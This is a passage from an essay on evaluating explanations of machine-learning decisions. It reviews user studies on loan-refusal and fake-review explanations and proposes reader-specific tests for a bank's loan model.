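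John-Mathews took a real case from a German credit dataset, a woman whom a model refused but would have accepted if she had been a man. He asked 800 people to imagine that they had her characteristics and that a bank had refused them a loan of €1,500. The model used gender for half of them, while both the model and the description left it out for the rest. Each person received either no explanation, a table of the points given for each fact, a chart of Shapley values, or two counterfactuals. Each of the eight groups had 100 people, and all could comment freely on the decision.

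| Explanation | Criticised the decision when the model used gender | Criticised it when the model did not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | Not reported |
| Points table | 51% | 35% |
| Shapley chart | 55% | 44% |
| Counterfactuals | 38% | 39% |

People who saw the points table criticised the sexist decision significantly more often than the other one. Those who saw the Shapley chart rated the sexist decision less fair and trusted it less. Those who saw the counterfactuals reacted to the two decisions in much the same way.

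A company that chose explanations by how few customer complaints they drew would therefore choose the counterfactuals, the only explanation that significantly reduced criticism of the sexist decision. It could do this without knowing about the sexism or intending to hide it.

The counterfactuals hid the problem because John-Mathews limited them to facts an applicant could change, namely the amount and length of the loan, so they could not mention gender. Both groups read the same text. Counterfactuals without that limit can expose discrimination, as those for the law-school model did. Some of the advice was also useless. According to one of the two counterfactuals, the bank would have approved a loan of between €3,000 and €4,000, at least twice what the applicant had asked for.

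The results for the points table are less certain. In the version in the paper's appendix, the points for the sexist decision add up to 243, above the 210 needed for approval, although the text gives a total of 201. If participants saw that version, some may have objected to the arithmetic. The experiment also counted criticism of any kind, so it does not show how many people recognised the sexism.

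John-Mathews considers having companies also test how well explanations expose unfairness. The result would depend on who took part. Among people with higher education who saw the points table or the Shapley chart, 62% criticised the sexist decision and 46% criticised the other decision. Among people with less education, the figures were 40% and 31%, a difference that could be due to chance. An explanation might therefore pass a test with graduates but fail to alert many of the bank's customers to unfairness.

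John-Mathews proposes two remedies. In the first, regulators set a definition of interpretability so that auditors can examine models without relying on users' reactions. In the second, companies stage unfair decisions and check whether many different kinds of people notice them. John-Mathews presents these as opposite approaches, but an auditor could also run the staged tests, which would stop a company from choosing participants likely to give the result it wants.

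### When people prefer an explanation nobody has checked

People can strongly prefer an explanation even when its faithfulness is unknown. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) wanted to help online shoppers understand why a system had labelled a product review as fake. They interviewed ten people about how they judge reviews. For example, the participants distrusted long, polished or pushy reviews and trusted those that mentioned both good and bad points. The researchers then instructed ChatGPT to classify reviews and explain its decisions using the same kinds of clues.

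In one study, 166 people saw six reviews, each with a written explanation and a version that highlighted important words. They compared the two on a scale from −2 (strongly favouring the highlighting) to +2 (strongly favouring the text). On average, they favoured the text on every measure, with scores of 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for ease of understanding, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for help with decisions.

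These ratings contain less information than they seem to. Satisfaction and ease of understanding had a correlation of about 0.99, and most of the other ratings were also correlated. Naveed and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which people form one overall impression and repeat it for every question. A high rating for "helped me make a better decision" may therefore mean only that people liked the explanation. The researchers did not measure whether anyone judged reviews more accurately, and ChatGPT had classified all the reviews correctly, so there were no mistakes to notice.

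They also did not test whether the written reasons were the real basis for ChatGPT's answers. The highlighted words came from a different classifier, so the study compared explanations of two systems. Since the prompt told ChatGPT to use clues that people already believed in, its explanations would probably have sounded reasonable whether or not they were accurate. Some of those beliefs were unreliable. For example, one participant had trusted a fake review because it used plain, repetitive English.

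Naveed and colleagues say that a method may reflect the model accurately but mean nothing to the reader, or make sense to the reader without anyone knowing whether it is true of the model. They recommend testing both whether an explanation is accurate and whether it makes sense to the reader. An explanation should be consistent with how the system reached its decision and point to evidence that lets people judge the decision for themselves and contest it if the evidence is weak.

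How much it matters that an explanation misdescribes the model depends on what readers can check. One explanation in the study was that a reviewer had described the same product as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. A shopper can see that inconsistency and doubt the review because of it, even if the classifier responded to something else. A refused applicant who is told her income was too low cannot check that claim in the same way.

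### The case for keeping algorithmic scores

Readers are poor judges of faithfulness because they see the explanation and not the model. An algorithmic test can catch an explanation that is convincing but false. For instance, guided backpropagation's pictures looked convincing, but they barely changed when researchers randomised the network's weights. A similar check could be run in the fake-review study by removing the inconsistency about the presents from the review and asking ChatGPT to classify it again.

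Algorithmic scores also cost less than user studies. A bank comparing 12 explanation methods, each with five settings, would have 60 versions to test. With 50 volunteers for each version at £12 a person, a user study would cost £36,000. A program could score all 60 overnight, and if it ruled out all but three, the study would cost £1,800. The bank can repeat the scoring whenever it updates its model, and an outsider with access to the model can confirm the result. Volunteers learn from taking part, so they cannot repeat a test as if it were new. The bank also does not have to show false explanations to real applicants to discover that they are harmful.

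Faithfulness scores can conflict when they test different claims, so these advantages don't determine which score the bank should use. It should choose one that tests the claim made in the explanation.

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose replacing user studies with automated measures only after checking that the measures predict success at a particular task. A bank could compute a score for each of eight versions of its refusal notice, then count how many volunteers using each version find an error in a file. If the versions with higher scores also helped more people, the bank could use the score to screen later versions. It would need to repeat the comparison from time to time, because developers may find ways to raise the score that help nobody.

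Some scores, such as those for faithfulness, are worth keeping even if they do not predict usefulness. An applicant who will act on an explanation needs it at least to be faithful to the model, and clarity does not make up for a false reason. Moshkovitz and colleagues note an exception for people who only want to know whether to rely on an output. An explanation that helps them check the output may serve them well, even if it does not describe the model.

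### One loan model, four readers

A bank that has screened out unfaithful explanations can test the rest on the people who will use them. The table gives one possible test for each type of reader, using the same loan model throughout. The bank, or preferably a regulator, should set the conditions for failure in advance so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results.

| Reader | Task | Measure | Result that counts as failure |
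|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find faults planted in copies of the model | Faults found, and sound copies wrongly reported as faulty | No more faults found than with ordinary test results, or more false reports |
| Loan officer | Decide applications, some of which contain planted errors | Errors caught, and good recommendations wrongly rejected | Fewer errors caught than with the score alone |
| Applicant | Find a wrong record, or choose a change that would lead to approval | Correct answers, checked by running the model | No better than with a bare refusal |
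| Auditor | Identify which models discriminate | Discriminatory models found, and fair ones wrongly accused | More than one in ten missed, or no better than testing decisions directly |

To test whether explanations help developers, the bank might make ten copies of its model and plant a fault in five. One faulty copy could treat a blank employment field as zero years in a job. Half the developers would work with ordinary test results, and the other half would also have explanations. The bank would need to count false reports as well as faults found, because a developer who called every copy faulty would catch all five.

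The officers' test needs cases with a known right answer, but the bank does not know which of the people it refused would have repaid. It can create such cases by planting errors. An officer might receive 40 files, 10 of which contain a bank statement proving the applicant made a payment the model counted as missed. In the other 30, the records are correct and experienced colleagues agree with the model.

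| | Errors caught (of 10) | Good recommendations accepted (of 30) | Correct decisions (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 6 | 21 | 27 |
| Score and explanation | 4 | 27 | 31 |

With these results, the explanation would raise the number of correct decisions from 27 to 31 and still fail the test. Officers would make fewer mistakes overall but catch fewer of the errors that the model cannot see, which would harm applicants whose records are wrong. If the bank employs officers partly to catch those errors, the explanation has made them worse at that part of the job. A bank that disagreed could set a different condition for failure, but it would have to defend that choice openly before seeing the results.

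A bank can first test its refusal notices on volunteers. Suppose 90 of 100 volunteers call a notice clear, but only 32 choose a change that the model would accept, compared with 30 of 100 who were told only that the loan was refused. The notice has failed, even though it would have done well in a satisfaction survey. Volunteers cannot show whether real applicants are able to make the changes, so the bank should also record how many people who follow its advice later get a loan. A regulator could test the complaints process by submitting complaints about planted errors and counting how many lead to a corrected record and a new decision within a month.

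The auditor could receive 20 models, 10 of which treat women worse and are built to hide it, as were the models that got past LIME and SHAP. Submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex might reveal 9 of the 10, while reading explanations reveals 6. The explanations would then have failed to detect discrimination reliably, though they might still help the auditor work out how a model discriminates once the pairs have revealed it.

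An explanation may well work for one reader and fail for another. Developers may use a full SHAP chart to find faults in the model, even if applicants can't use it. A single counterfactual may help an applicant but be almost useless to an auditor. The bank should therefore report each result separately instead of averaging them. When it changes the model, it can rerun the algorithmic checks at once. It needs new volunteers mainly when the explanations take a new form, different people start to read them, or the new model makes different kinds of mistakes.
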